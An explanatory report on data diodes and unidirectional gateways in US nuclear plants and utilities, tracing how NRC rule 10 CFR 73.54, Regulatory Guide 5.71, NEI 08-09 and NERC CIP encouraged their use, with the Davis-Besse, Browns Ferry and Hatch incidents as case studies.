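# Data diodes in US nuclear plants and electric utilities: how regulation drove their adoption

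## Data diodes and the regulators of American power plants

A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass between two computer networks in only one direction. Military and intelligence agencies used it first, because they wanted to bring information into classified networks without letting secrets out, and a link that physically could not carry data backwards gave a firmer guarantee than software. In the United States, the device later spread to civilian power plants, where it mostly works in the opposite direction, sending readings from the plant's control network to engineers and managers without letting any data in.

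Two sets of rules account for much of that spread. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, issued a cyber security rule in 2009 and accompanying guidance. The companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow separate standards, known as NERC CIP. Under both sets of rules, operators had no government list of approved devices. They chose their own products and had to justify the choice.

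### The hardware

An ordinary fibre-optic link between two machines uses two fibres. At each end, a light-emitting diode sends pulses down one fibre and an optical sensor reads the pulses arriving on the other. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence department, describes a data diode made from this equipment by leaving out one fibre. Light still travels from the sender's light-emitting diode to the receiver's sensor, but there is no fibre to carry light back.

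Stevens rested the guarantee on two facts that a person can check by looking. No fibre runs from the receiving machine's transmit port to the sending machine's receive port, and nobody has swapped the receiving sensor for a part that can also emit light. If both hold, the software on either side may be as hostile as it likes without changing the direction of flow. (Some optical equipment sends and receives over a single fibre. Stevens ruled it out for this reason.)

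Much off-the-shelf equipment will not transmit unless it detects an incoming signal. Stevens solved this problem by adding a third transceiver solely to send a carrier signal to the sender. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) instead used an optical splitter to feed some of the sender's light back to it, and they covered the receiver's unused transmit port with electrical tape. Their parts cost about $70 in spring 2025. Commercial products can cost more than $100,000, so the one-way link itself is evidently not what makes them expensive.

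A commercial unit applies the same principle in a sturdier form. *Unidirectional Security Gateways*, a 2013 conference paper by Andrew Ginter of the vendor Waterfall Security Solutions, describes the typical arrangement as two appliances joined by a fibre. The first contains a transmitter and no receiver, and the second contains a receiver and no transmitter.

### Why ordinary software fails across it

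Most network software assumes two-way communication. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web, mail and database traffic, opens each connection with a handshake in which one machine sends a request, the other acknowledges it, and the first confirms. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current internet standard, defines a state in which a machine that has sent its request waits for the matching reply. That reply cannot cross a data diode, so the connection never opens. TCP's reliability also fails, because it depends on resending whatever the other end has not acknowledged. The lookup that finds another machine's address on a local network needs a reply too, so Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address by hand.

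UDP, a simpler protocol, works over a one-way link because it sends packets without waiting for acknowledgement, but it does not resend lost packets. When Story and den Besten sent a billion random bits through their diode 10,000 times with netcat, a common network utility, only 93.89% of the transfers arrived intact. In tests with their own Linux program, they traced 99.99% of the packet loss to the receiving program, which emptied its buffer too slowly, rather than the fibre. After they enlarged the packets, used a separate thread to write out the data and capped the speed, all 10,000 transfers succeeded. Their finished program also sends every block of data twice and ends with a checksum so the receiver can detect a bad transfer.

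The receiving side still cannot tell the sender that a message is missing. Stevens proposed numbering the messages so that the receiving side could list the gaps. A person would then report the list to the sending side by some means other than the network, because even a narrow electronic return path could carry hidden data. For a plant that sends out a steady stream of measurements, a lost message is a tolerable nuisance because the next reading soon follows, though engineers may later find a hole in the record.

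### Unidirectional gateways and the replica historian

Utilities usually buy a unidirectional gateway, which is a data diode sold with software on each side. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that publishes technical standards, writes in its glossary entry *unidirectional gateway* that the software "replicates databases and emulates protocol servers and devices".

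One way to run a two-way protocol over a data diode is to end the connection at a proxy on the protected side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a proxy program that stands in for the remote server. It accepts the control device's connection and acknowledges each message as it copies the contents onto the one-way link. On the other side, a second program communicates with the real server in a separate session, and none of the server's replies go back across the link. The control device therefore gets all the acknowledgements its protocol requires, but they prove only that the proxy received the data.

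The other way is to copy a whole server, usually the historian, the database in which a plant records its process measurements. In Ginter's description, the plant keeps its historian on the control network and installs a second one on the business network. Software on the control network queries the first historian as any other client would, then sends the results through the one-way hardware. Software on the business network logs in to the second historian and inserts the time-stamped records. Employees who want data such as last night's turbine temperatures query the replica. Ginter presented database replication as routine in 2013, but in 1999 Stevens had called it only "theoretically possible" because the commercial databases of the time usually required a two-way link between original and copy.

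If the data is in a controller that has no database to copy, the gateway imitates the controller instead. Ginter's example is Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol. The inside software polls the controller for all its values, and the outside software stores them and answers Modbus queries as if it were the controller.

Ginter insists that such software does not relay two-way protocols. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, describes most vendors' products as doing roughly that, with a proxy at each end to satisfy the handshake. The disagreement matters little because in either design the hardware, not the software, fixes the direction of data flow. An intruder who takes over the replica historian gets a copy of the plant's readings but no path to the plant. The control network cannot even detect whether the receiving machine is switched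 on.

With a data diode, operators can no longer have a turbine manufacturer log in from its own offices to diagnose a fault. Ginter, who sells the gateways, says they can instead send out live pictures of the control screens while the manufacturer's engineer talks plant staff through the repair by telephone. Scott thought that in many cases the drawbacks of a data diode "far outweigh the pros", and reported that few makers of industrial control systems had yet approved their products for use with one.

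### How a firewall differs

A firewall at the same boundary can also block incoming traffic. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), NIST's handbook for industrial systems, treats firewalls as the usual main protection for such equipment and unidirectional gateways as an alternative. It explains that a firewall uses software to enforce rules that the user defines, while nobody can program a data diode to pass traffic both ways, "because the hardware is incapable".

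The direction of flow through a firewall is a setting, which an administrator can get wrong and an intruder can change by exploiting a flaw in the firewall's code. Even a rule that allows only outbound connections lets packets in, because a firewall that permits an outgoing TCP connection must also admit the replies. Stouffer and colleagues observe that companies vary considerably in how they control traffic leaving the control network, and advise making the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones.

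In 2015 Scott put the price of a firewall at $1,000 or more and that of an industrial gateway at $100,000 or more. But a firewall needs skilled staff to maintain and audit its rules for as long as it runs. The gateway has no direction rules to maintain, although its software needs updates and often the vendor's help. Scott also knew of no reported case of anyone turning a data diode into a two-way link. This is weak evidence by itself, because few people had access to the equipment (Scott himself lists "security through obscurity" among its strengths). A better reason for confidence is that the diode has no return path.

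That confidence applies to only one link. Ginter's claim that a gateway stops every online attack from outside depends on the gateway being the control network's only online connection. A forgotten modem or an infected USB drive would bypass the gateway. The one-way hardware also doesn't inspect the data it carries, so whatever the sending side transmits through the fibre comes out at the other end.

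### Secrets in, or control signals out

What a data diode protects depends on the direction in which its owner installs it. On a classified network, data comes in and nothing leaves. Stevens designed his device for this case and showed that secrets on the receiving network stay there even if malicious software is running on both sides. The receiving network is still exposed to whatever arrives, including viruses, though Scott notes that an attacker can never learn through the link whether an attack worked.

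A power plant installs the diode in the reverse direction, so that measurements can leave but nothing can enter. Nobody outside can then use the link to scan the control system, flood it with traffic or issue it a command. Stevens worked out this use in 1999 for two networks that hold equally sensitive data but where one is under tighter control than the other. He also explained that a diode should not point outwards from a network that holds secrets, because hostile code could send them out through it.

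Story and den Besten connect the inbound arrangement with Bell-LaPadula, a formal model of confidentiality, because if information cannot leave a system, it stays secret even when an attacker has compromised the system. They connect the outbound arrangement with Biba, a formal model of integrity, because less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted system that receives nothing from them. The outbound arrangement is clearly better for a plant, since an outsider who can stop a pump may cause an accident, while one who can only read its temperature learns little of importance. An owner worried mainly about theft, such as an AI company guarding its model weights, would get little protection from a diode installed the way power plants install it.

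### The regulators

Two separate systems of regulation cover American power plants. A company needs an NRC licence to operate a nuclear plant, and it answers to the agency for as long as the plant runs. The NRC writes regulations, attaches conditions to licences and sends inspectors. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, has no legal authority, but it drafts guidance for the whole industry, including NEI 08-09, a model for the cyber security plans that licensees submit to the NRC.

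For the grid, reliability standards are written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, with heavy participation from utilities. The standards become enforceable in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Under a 2005 law, FERC can also send a standard back or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it does not write standards itself. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security, and one of them, CIP-005, governs the electronic boundary around grid control systems.

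NERC's standards apply to owners and operators of the grid whether or not they hold a licence, and violations can bring penalties. Stouffer and colleagues report that NERC fined an American energy company $10 million in 2019 for cyber security violations between 2015 and 2018.

### Regulations, guides and licence commitments

Several kinds of documents apply to a nuclear plant's network, and some have more force than others. A regulation binds every licensee within its scope. The NRC's regulations, including the 2009 cyber rule, are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

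The NRC states in *Regulatory Guide Review, Development, Revision, and Withdrawal Process* (2013), an instruction to its staff, that regulatory guides "do not impose requirements". They describe methods that the staff has already found acceptable for meeting a regulation. A licensee may use another method if it can demonstrate that the method satisfies the regulation. According to the notice that the NRC prints on its guides, an alternative is acceptable if it supports the findings the agency must make to issue or continue a licence.

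Industry guidance, such as NEI's, starts with even less authority because a private body wrote it, but the NRC can give it weight by endorsing it. *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages*, a commentary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes official endorsements of industry guides as one of the usual ways the agency makes its expectations clear.

This voluntary guidance can become binding on individual plants. A licensee must submit a cyber security plan that commits it to particular protections, and the NRC approves the plan and ties it to the licence. If the licensee has copied a paragraph from a guide into its plan, that paragraph becomes binding and inspectors can enforce it. Under the 2013 instruction, a plant whose licensing basis includes an old version of a guide need not adopt the revised one, although NRC staff may apply the new version if the licensee later proposes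 a change on the same subject. The wording of a guide when a plant writes its plan may therefore matter more than anything the NRC publishes later.

Rules can also be performance-based or prescriptive. A performance-based rule requires a result, such as keeping outside attackers from reaching the reactor's safety systems, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A prescriptive rule specifies the method, such as a one-way device between two particular networks. Inspectors can check compliance with a prescriptive rule quickly, but the rule may stay in force after the technology it names is obsolete. A performance-based rule leaves room for better methods, but the company must prove that its method is good enough, and the regulator must be able to judge the proof. The 2009 nuclear rule is largely performance-based. The CIP standards are more prescriptive, with numbered requirements that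 apply to defined classes of equipment.

Regulation influences the choice of hardware through the burden of proof. A licensee that relies on a firewall has to show that the firewall's rules are correct today and that its staff will keep them correct through every later change. A licensee with a data diode can instead support its claim that data flows only one way by showing that there is no return fibre. Once a regulatory guide has named a method as acceptable, it in practice adds a mild prescription to a performance-based rule, because a licensee that chooses another method has to make and pay for its own case.

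## From the post-2001 security orders to the 2009 nuclear cyber rule

The NRC's security regulations for power plants had gone nearly 30 years without a substantial revision when the agency came to rewrite them, and the threats they listed did not include a computer attack. The NRC issued its first emergency order on the subject in February 2002 and a permanent regulation in March 2009, and most of the steps in between were stopgaps.

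### The emergency orders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC tightened security through orders because they can change the terms of an existing licence at once. A new regulation would have required a published draft and public comment. Most of the measures the NRC has described publicly concern patrols, barriers and background checks. But order EA-02-026, of 25 February 2002, also directed licensees to "consider and address cyber safety and security vulnerabilities", according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

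A second order, EA-03-086, followed on 29 April 2003. It revised the design basis threat, the NRC's profile of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their skills and weapons. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) explains that this order required licensees to address additional characteristics of a cyber attack. The NRC withholds the details of both orders, so outsiders cannot tell how much network protection they required or whether either mentioned one-way links.

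The NRC told licensees that the first order's measures were temporary and would stay in effect until it had re-evaluated its whole security programme.

### Slammer at Davis-Besse

In January 2003, between the two orders, the Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software, got into the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC traced its route in *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a notice to reactor licensees. FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, protected its corporate network with a firewall that blocked the port Slammer used. But one of the company's consultants had a T1 line, a dedicated data connection, that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm came down this line from the consultant's company and spread through the corporate network into the plant's.

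The resulting traffic stopped the plant's computers from communicating. At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which helps them monitor the plant, and did not get it back for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed at 5:13 p.m. and stayed down for more than six hours. The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the control and protection functions kept working. The reactor also held no fuel at the time.

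A data diode between the plant network and the corporate network, installed to send data outwards only, would have kept Slammer out of the plant. Slammer could have crossed a diode pointing inwards, because it spread in single 376-byte UDP packets and needed no reply. A firewall at the same boundary, which FirstEnergy installed afterwards, would also have worked, as would a software patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. The incident is therefore good evidence for guarding the boundary of the plant network, but it does little to show that this requires one-way hardware. A diode also would not have fixed the underlying fault, a connection that nobody had properly controlled. If the consultant's line had run straight into the plant network, it would have bypassed a diode as easily as it bypassed the existing firewall.

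NRC regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication" with other systems, according to the agency's press release about the worm, *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003). The worm had disabled monitoring computers that the NRC did not classify as safety-related.

In its 2002 order, the NRC had alerted licensees to external connections that bypass their network protections. FirstEnergy's information technology staff handled the order without telling the plant's computer engineers what they had done. The NRC nevertheless found no violation, and its notice to the other plants required no action.

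Markey (2003), a Massachusetts congressman, wrote to the NRC's chairman that if such an infection broke no rule, the rules might need revision. He noted that the Safety Parameter Display System dated from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and he doubted that losing it could be irrelevant to safety. He added that future worms would not be "polite enough to attack only defueled plants", and asked whether the NRC would now require a firewall on every network connection to a plant.

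### Guidance in place of rules

By the time of Markey's letter, the NRC had begun pilot studies at four of the country's 104 reactors. The studies included attempts to break into the plants' systems and revealed common weaknesses in network architecture. In October 2004 the agency published NUREG/CR-6847, a method for plants to assess their own cyber security and look for the vulnerabilities that the orders required them to address.

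A self-assessment describes a plant at one moment, but plants kept adding digital equipment. NEI used the self-assessment method, and lessons from its development, to write NEI 04-04, a guide to setting up and maintaining a cyber security programme. On 23 December 2005 the NRC wrote to NEI that the guide offered an acceptable approach to an interim programme. The NRC had not yet proposed any comprehensive cyber regulation, so there was no permanent standard for judging the guide.

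Neither document created a legal duty, and the NRC later decided that NUREG/CR-6847 was not an acceptable way to comply with the 2009 rule. In *Integrated Comment Responses Supporting Final Rule* (2008), the NRC explained that it considered NEI 04-04 less detailed than the guidance it was preparing.

### Cyber attack joins the design basis threat

In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat by regulation and to consider twelve factors, including an assessment of "physical, cyber, biochemical, and other terrorist threats". The draft that the NRC published that November included cyber attacks only by implication. The public comments hardly discussed them. About 820 of the 919 comments urged the NRC to consider steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft. One commenter asked for an independent study of the computer systems at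 nuclear plants and for a procedure to detect attacks and recover from them.

The NRC rejected the aircraft barriers because it considered active defence against an air attack the military's job, but it accepted that licensees should defend against cyber attacks. The final rule, published on 19 March 2007, added a paragraph whose full text is "A cyber attack." The accompanying explanation defined this as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers to alter or destroy data and code, deny access to systems, or stop the equipment they control. To justify the addition, the NRC cited the programmes that the industry had already started and the government's 2003 cyberspace strategy, which predicted that such attacks would become more capable and more frequent.

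The addition made cyber attack a permanent part of what every plant had to withstand. But the design basis threat describes only the attacker, and does not specify which computers a licensee must protect or require a plan that the NRC can inspect. The NRC had put those requirements in a separate draft, published in October 2006 as one paragraph of a much larger proposed rule on guards, barriers and access.

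### Browns Ferry and Hatch

On 19 August 2006, while both rules were in preparation, a network fault forced operators to shut down Unit 3 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The reactor had lost both of the pumps that recirculate water through it, and the plant's procedures required a manual shutdown. The NRC described the event in a notice to other licensees in April 2007. The plant's owner had found that the controllers that set the pumps' speed stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the control network. A programmable controller on the same network had also failed. The owner could not establish whether that controller caused the excessive traffic or whether traffic from another source overwhelmed all the devices.

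A data diode at the plant's boundary would probably have made no difference. The Register (2007) quoted an explanation that the control network linked a very large number of devices inside the plant but had no connection outside it. If so, the network was already more isolated than a diode would have made it. The remedies were sturdier controllers, limits on internal traffic, or a network split into smaller parts.

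Browns Ferry showed that equipment not classed as safety-related, in this case the pumps, could cause a reactor shutdown. In a July 2007 reply to a congressional letter about the event, the NRC (2007) wrote that its coming rule would require plants to protect any system that could adversely affect safety, security or emergency preparedness.

The shutdown at the Hatch plant in Georgia is a better argument for one-way hardware. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that on 7 March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on one computer on the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the primary control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on both. Unit 2 then went into a 48-hour emergency shutdown.

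A two-way link caused the Hatch incident, with no attack involved. The link connected a business computer that only needed to read data to a control system that should not have accepted data from it. An outward-pointing diode would have blocked any change from the business side, whether made by an intruder or a well-meaning engineer. It would also have prevented two-way synchronisation, so the plant could only have copied data from the control system to the business computer.

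Of the three incidents, a diode would very likely have prevented the shutdown at Hatch and the plant's part of the infection at Davis-Besse. At Davis-Besse, a firewall would have worked equally well.

### The text of 10 CFR 73.54

The NRC published the final rule on 27 March 2009. Commenters had objected that guards do not run cyber security, and the agency agreed that the work needed its own experts. It therefore moved the cyber paragraph into its own section, 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. The move would also make the requirements easier to extend to other kinds of facility later.

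Under paragraph (a), a licensee's central duty is to provide "high assurance" that its digital equipment is adequately protected against any cyber attack within the design basis threat. The phrase "high assurance" comes from the rules on physical protection, and the section attaches no number or test to it. The licensee must show that its protection is good enough, but only against attacks within the design basis threat, which the NRC does not intend to cover every conceivable attack.

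The duty extends to systems associated with four kinds of function:

- safety-related and important-to-safety functions
- security functions
- emergency preparedness functions, including communications with the outside
- support systems whose compromise would harm any of the other functions

The 2009 rule covers much more equipment than the send-only requirement did in 2003. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the notice that accompanied the rule, explains that emergency preparedness equipment usually includes a wide variety of plant monitoring systems. The display that Slammer disabled at Davis-Besse would probably now fall within the rule.

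Paragraph (a) also lists the harms to prevent: damage to the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, denial of access to systems, and disruption of their operation. An outward-pointing diode helps against all of these when the attack has to enter through the link. It does not protect the confidentiality of data that someone inside sends out, so it could meet only part of the rule's requirements.

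Under paragraph (b), the licensee analyses its own systems, identifies the assets that need protection and runs a programme to protect them as part of the plant's physical security. The NRC does not supply a list of equipment.

Paragraph (c) requires security controls and "defense-in-depth protective strategies" that let the plant detect, respond to and recover from an attack. It also requires the protected functions to continue, a requirement the NRC tightened after a commenter complained that the draft left no room for measures to keep systems working.

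Another commenter asked whether defence in depth meant real-time backups. The NRC replied with a six-part definition. The plant's network must have layers that can each detect and contain unauthorised activity, and each layer must be protected from its neighbours. The mechanisms that separate the layers must use diverse technologies, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. The design must slow an attacker long enough for staff to respond. It must have no single point of failure, and the plant must be able to recover from a disaster.

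A data diode fits parts of this definition well. It protects one layer from the next, and because it works physically, it adds diversity to a network whose other barriers are software. But it cannot restore a damaged system, and a plant that relied on a diode alone would have the single point of failure that the NRC had ruled out.

Paragraph (d) requires licensees to train staff, manage cyber risk and evaluate changes to protected assets before making them. It would have covered the Hatch update only if the licensee had counted a computer on the business network among those assets. A 2015 amendment also required licensees to notify the NRC of cyber security events.

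The rule also requires each licensee to write a cyber security plan that describes how it will meet the rule at its site and how it will detect attacks, limit their consequences, correct exploited weaknesses and restore damaged systems. Licensees of existing plants had to submit this plan for approval as a licence amendment, with a proposed timetable, by 23 November 2009. The NRC dropped a similar requirement for the other security plans covered by the 2009 rulemaking because it had reviewed those in 2004 and expected few changes, but cyber security was new enough that it wanted to see each plan first.

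The licensee does not have to submit its procedures, site analysis or supporting technical information, although NRC inspectors may examine them. The agency therefore approves only a description of the method in advance. The detailed justification for a particular device can stay in the licensee's files, where an inspector may read it years later.

Section 73.54 does not mention data diodes, one-way links or even the firewall that Markey had wanted on every connection. The NRC accordingly classes the rule as performance-based in a 2014 history of its cyber regulation. The agency took the same approach during the rulemaking, when a commenter proposed requiring licensees to discover attacks within minutes. It shared the concern but set no time limit, and instead required licensees to detect attacks soon enough to keep them from harming the protected systems.

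### Cost and flexibility

The industry's main complaint about the wider rulemaking was that the NRC had gone beyond its own orders. Companies had expected a regulation that made the existing measures permanent. NEI asked why the agency had not imposed the new provisions in 2003 if they mattered. Other commenters warned that the provisions would require significant extra spending and divert attention from active defence, and some thought the wording was so broad that it would unintentionally create new duties.

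The NRC answered that it had written the first order only five months after the attacks, under extraordinary conditions, and had always called it interim. Since then it had reviewed the plants' security plans and watched their exercises, and it saw no reason to ignore what it had learned. It also wanted clear rules for companies about to apply to build new reactors. And the law did not let it turn orders into regulations without public comment.

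The NRC accepted one objection, from a commenter who noted that it kept citing a changing threat environment although it had admitted that the threat had not changed since 2005. The agency agreed that a changing threat could not justify the requirements that went beyond the orders. It justified them instead as safety improvements worth their cost, under the regulation that limits what it may impose on plants already operating. Its cost estimates therefore became part of the legal case for the rule.

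Commenters objected that those estimates were too low, and that the NRC made the burden look small by averaging the cost of some measures over every site when only a few would have to pay. The agency conceded that the averages could mislead and reported separate figures for the affected sites where it could. It also raised estimates that commenters had shown to be low and included each licensee's cost of reviewing its plans and procedures.

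The NRC had asked for information on the feasibility, cost and time of the new measures, but it reported only one reply about cyber security. That commenter argued that electric utilities, chemical plants and refineries with similar control systems had already shown such programmes to be feasible, and that the cost would depend on their scope. This was fair, but it meant that the cost of compliance would depend on what each licensee chose to install and what the NRC would accept. Plants had to submit their plans two months before the agency published its guide to the rule, RG 5.71, and five months before the April 2010 edition of the industry's model plan, NEI 08-09.

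## How the 2010 guidance made one-way hardware the easy way to comply

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 (January 2010) and the industry's NEI 08-09 Revision 6 (April 2010) supplied a model network and a list of what the devices between its parts must do, both of which 10 CFR 73.54 had left open. Neither document requires a plant to use a data diode, but a licensee that follows either document has less to write, test and maintain if it uses a diode.

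### The defensive levels in Regulatory Guide 5.71

In section C.3.2 of the guide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an acceptable network as five concentric defensive levels, with Level 4 in the middle and the public on the outside. The levels roughly match a plant's physical security areas, which run inwards from the public area through the corporate, owner-controlled and protected areas to the vital area. The match is only rough because a computer's level depends on its function and connections rather than its location.

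Level 4 is for critical digital assets, the devices a plant must protect because safety, security or emergency functions depend on them. The guide's Level 4 list covers assets that perform safety, important-to-safety and security functions, and any support systems that could harm those functions if an attacker took them over. The 2009 rule also protects emergency preparedness equipment, but the guide leaves it off the list, probably because much of it has to exchange messages with people outside the plant. Computers that only collect data from the plant belong in Level 3 or higher. The guide assigns no particular equipment to the outer levels.

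Data may flow only outwards from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. Further out, two-way traffic is acceptable if it passes through a device that enforces the plant's policy, but a machine in a lower level may never initiate communication with one in a higher level. To prevent an obvious workaround, the guide also requires the plant to protect any less important system as strictly as a safety system if the two communicate in both directions.

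"One-way" here describes the traffic, not the hardware, and the guide gives both firewalls and diodes as examples of boundary devices. In principle, a licensee could therefore try to enforce the outward flow with a firewall. Appendix C makes this difficult at Level 4 because it prohibits information of any kind, "including handshaking protocols", from passing in directly from a lower level. An ordinary firewall rule that permits outgoing TCP connections also admits the replies, so it doesn't meet this requirement. A diode does, because it physically can't carry traffic inward.

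The NRC staff's first preference was digital isolation, with no communication path between a critical digital asset and any other device. Isolation is cheap and secure, but it leaves engineers without live readings. A data diode is the closest option to isolation that still delivers those readings.

A computer that is isolated or behind a diode stays in the programme. The guide classes a system behind a one-way device as indirectly connected, like one that receives files on a thumb drive. The NRC reasoned that malicious code can still arrive on portable media or diagnostic equipment, and that someone may add a component without noticing that it has built-in communications.

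### The industry's template

NEI 08-09 Revision 6, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), is largely a template. Appendix A is a complete cyber security plan with brackets where the licensee inserts details of its site, and the instructions advise against changing the rest. Appendices D and E contain the security controls, which the plan adopts by reference. Most plants used this template.

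NEI negotiated the text with the NRC. It submitted Revision 3 in September 2009 and answered the agency's questions in a series of letters the following spring. In one of them, *Industry Supplemental Responses to NRC Draft RAIs on NEI 08-09*, Roe (2010) asked the NRC to state that the new revision settled all the general questions and that licensees should use it to replace the plans they had filed while the NRC was still reviewing Revision 3.

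NEI's version is looser than the NRC's in several places. The NRC's guide would prevent remote access to the most protected level, while NEI's template would control or restrict it. The NRC prohibits machines in lower levels from starting communication with those in higher ones, but NEI accepts some direct communication if the licensee can show that an attacker who took over the link could not stop or degrade the functions on the protected side. A licensee could keep more two-way links under NEI's wording, but it had to justify each one in writing.

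### One line for a diode

The network architecture is one of the few parts of the template that a licensee has to write for itself. In Section 4.3 of Appendix A, the licensee describes which levels contain the safety and security systems, what boundaries and data-flow rules separate the levels, and how the plant enforces those rules.

For the third answer, the template distinguishes deterministic devices, whose behaviour does not depend on configurable rules, from all others. Its examples of deterministic boundaries are data diodes and air gaps. If the plant uses one, "the description can be brief", and the sample answer is a single clause stating that a data diode enforces the flow between two levels. The plan for a plant that uses a firewall must include the criteria the firewall will apply.

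This wording came out of the spring negotiations, when the NRC and the industry had not yet agreed on the plants' defensive strategy. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Responses* of March 2010 rewrote section 4.3 to show how much detail a plan needed, and the advantage for diodes began with that revision.

### Two places to put the boundary

Section 4.3 offers two model architectures. Both have four levels, with safety systems in Level 4 and security systems, such as those that control site access, in Levels 3 and 4. They differ in where the deterministic boundary goes.

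In what might be called the perimeter model, one or more deterministic devices separate Level 3 from Level 2, so nothing on the business side can reach the two inner levels. A firewall with an intrusion detection system separates Level 3 from Level 4. In the safety-only model, deterministic devices separate the safety systems from all other critical digital assets, and firewalls protect the security systems.

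The perimeter model protects more equipment, and a small plant might need only one diode for it. But if an attacker reaches Level 3 by some other route, such as an infected laptop, only a firewall separates him from the safety systems. The safety-only model is stronger against that attack but leaves the security systems dependent on firewall rules. Under Regulatory Guide 5.71, both boundaries would be one-way, but under NEI's template a licensee could satisfy the NRC with one-way hardware at only one of them.

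NEI tightened both models before the final version. In the March draft, the perimeter model allowed some security systems in Level 2, outside the diode, and its firewall had to meet only the flow-control requirements in Appendix D. The April text moved those systems inside the diode and added the much longer list of firewall requirements in Appendix E. For the safety-only model, it added a rule that critical digital assets in the same level may not share a network. The changes added work for plants that used a firewall but did not lengthen the description of the diode.

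### The 5 and 21 requirements

Appendix E, section 6 contains the list that later became a sales argument. It begins with five requirements for every device on a boundary between levels:

- physical and logical protection against tampering
- secure, encrypted management connections
- logging and alerts
- detection and blocking of malware that tries to cross
- the ability to examine traffic more closely than a stateful firewall, which tracks connections but does not look far into their contents

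The device must also have a rule set that meets 21 further requirements, "except in the case of data diodes".

Several of the 21 requirements concern filtering. The device must refuse all traffic the plant has not authorised, filter by address, port and protocol, and let users reach only the assets they need. It must also log accepted and rejected connections, send the logs to a central server and synchronise its clock with the protected equipment. Trained staff must review the logs. The plant must manage the device through a direct connection or a dedicated security network, test it before use and after every change to its rules, and update it every 92 days. The plant must also keep connections to a minimum so that staff can cut the control network off from the corporate network during an attack.

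Much of this would be meaningless for a diode, which has no ports to filter and no rules to test. But the software in a commercial gateway needs updates, logs and trained staff as much as a firewall does. NEI exempted diodes from the whole list rather than item by item. One of the 21 requirements describes how a diode can do its logging through an external device, although diodes are exempt from the list. Two of the five general requirements are a poor fit for a bare diode, because a fibre cannot detect malware or examine a protocol. A licensee would have to rely on the gateway's software for these or document another solution.

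The most demanding of the 21 is NEI's version of the handshake prohibition. The NRC applied it to traffic entering Level 4, while NEI applies it to traffic from any lower level to any higher one. Taken literally, NEI's version rules out any firewall rule that admits replies. Because it includes the word "directly", however, a licensee can end each connection at a proxy or at a bastion host, a hardened machine between the two networks, and argue that nothing passes straight through. The fifth general requirement gives the same two solutions as examples. In practice, then, a licensee that chooses a firewall also needs an intermediate machine and has to argue that the combination is good enough.

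Appendix D creates another problem for firewalls, because its control on information flow includes one-way data flows "using hardware mechanisms". In the perimeter model, NEI assigns this control to the firewall between Levels 3 and 4, which cannot enforce one-way flow in hardware. A licensee that copied the model would presumably have to treat the firewall as an alternative measure and document why it was adequate.

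### When a plant may leave out a control

Under section 3.1.6 of the template, a licensee records how it dealt with each control for its critical digital assets. It has three options. It can implement the control as written. It can use an alternative if it documents its reasons and an analysis showing that the alternative protects at least as well. Or it can omit the control if it documents that the attack path the control guards against does not exist. The licensee must replace any control that would interfere with safety, security or emergency functions.

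The option to omit a control favours physical barriers. A licensee with a diode can argue that no path exists from the business network, because there is no return fibre. A licensee with a firewall can argue that the path is guarded, but cannot easily argue that it does not exist, because a rule change could open it.

NEI also made this option broader than the NRC had. Under Regulatory Guide 5.71, a licensee may substitute or omit only the technical controls and must implement all the operational and management controls, including the requirements for boundary devices. To omit a technical control, it must carry out an attack-tree analysis, which maps the sequences of steps an attacker might take. NEI's template extends the three options to the operational and management controls and requires only an analysis.

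A diode removes only some attack paths, however. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for rating inspection findings, as a 2018 NEI addendum summarised it, recognises five: physical access, the supply chain, portable media, wired connections and wireless connections. A diode closes the wired path from the far side of one link. It does not protect against attacks over wired connections between machines on the protected side, or through any of the other four paths. A licensee could not, for instance, use the diode to justify unlimited password attempts on a control-room computer, because someone could still sit down at the keyboard.

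### The "21 of 26" claim

Vendors summarized the list in Appendix E as a count of exemptions. Waterfall Security's *Best Practices*, a web page of endorsements for the company's gateways, states that both NEI and the NRC exempt sites with one-way protection from "21 of 26 cyber-perimeter rules".

The count of 21 out of 26 is correct for NEI's list, which has 5 general requirements and 21 for the rule set, and exempts diodes from the 21. The corresponding list in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 has the same exception and the same 21 rule-set requirements. However, it has 6 general requirements because it lists intrusion detection and prevention separately, so the correct figure for the NRC is 21 out of 27.

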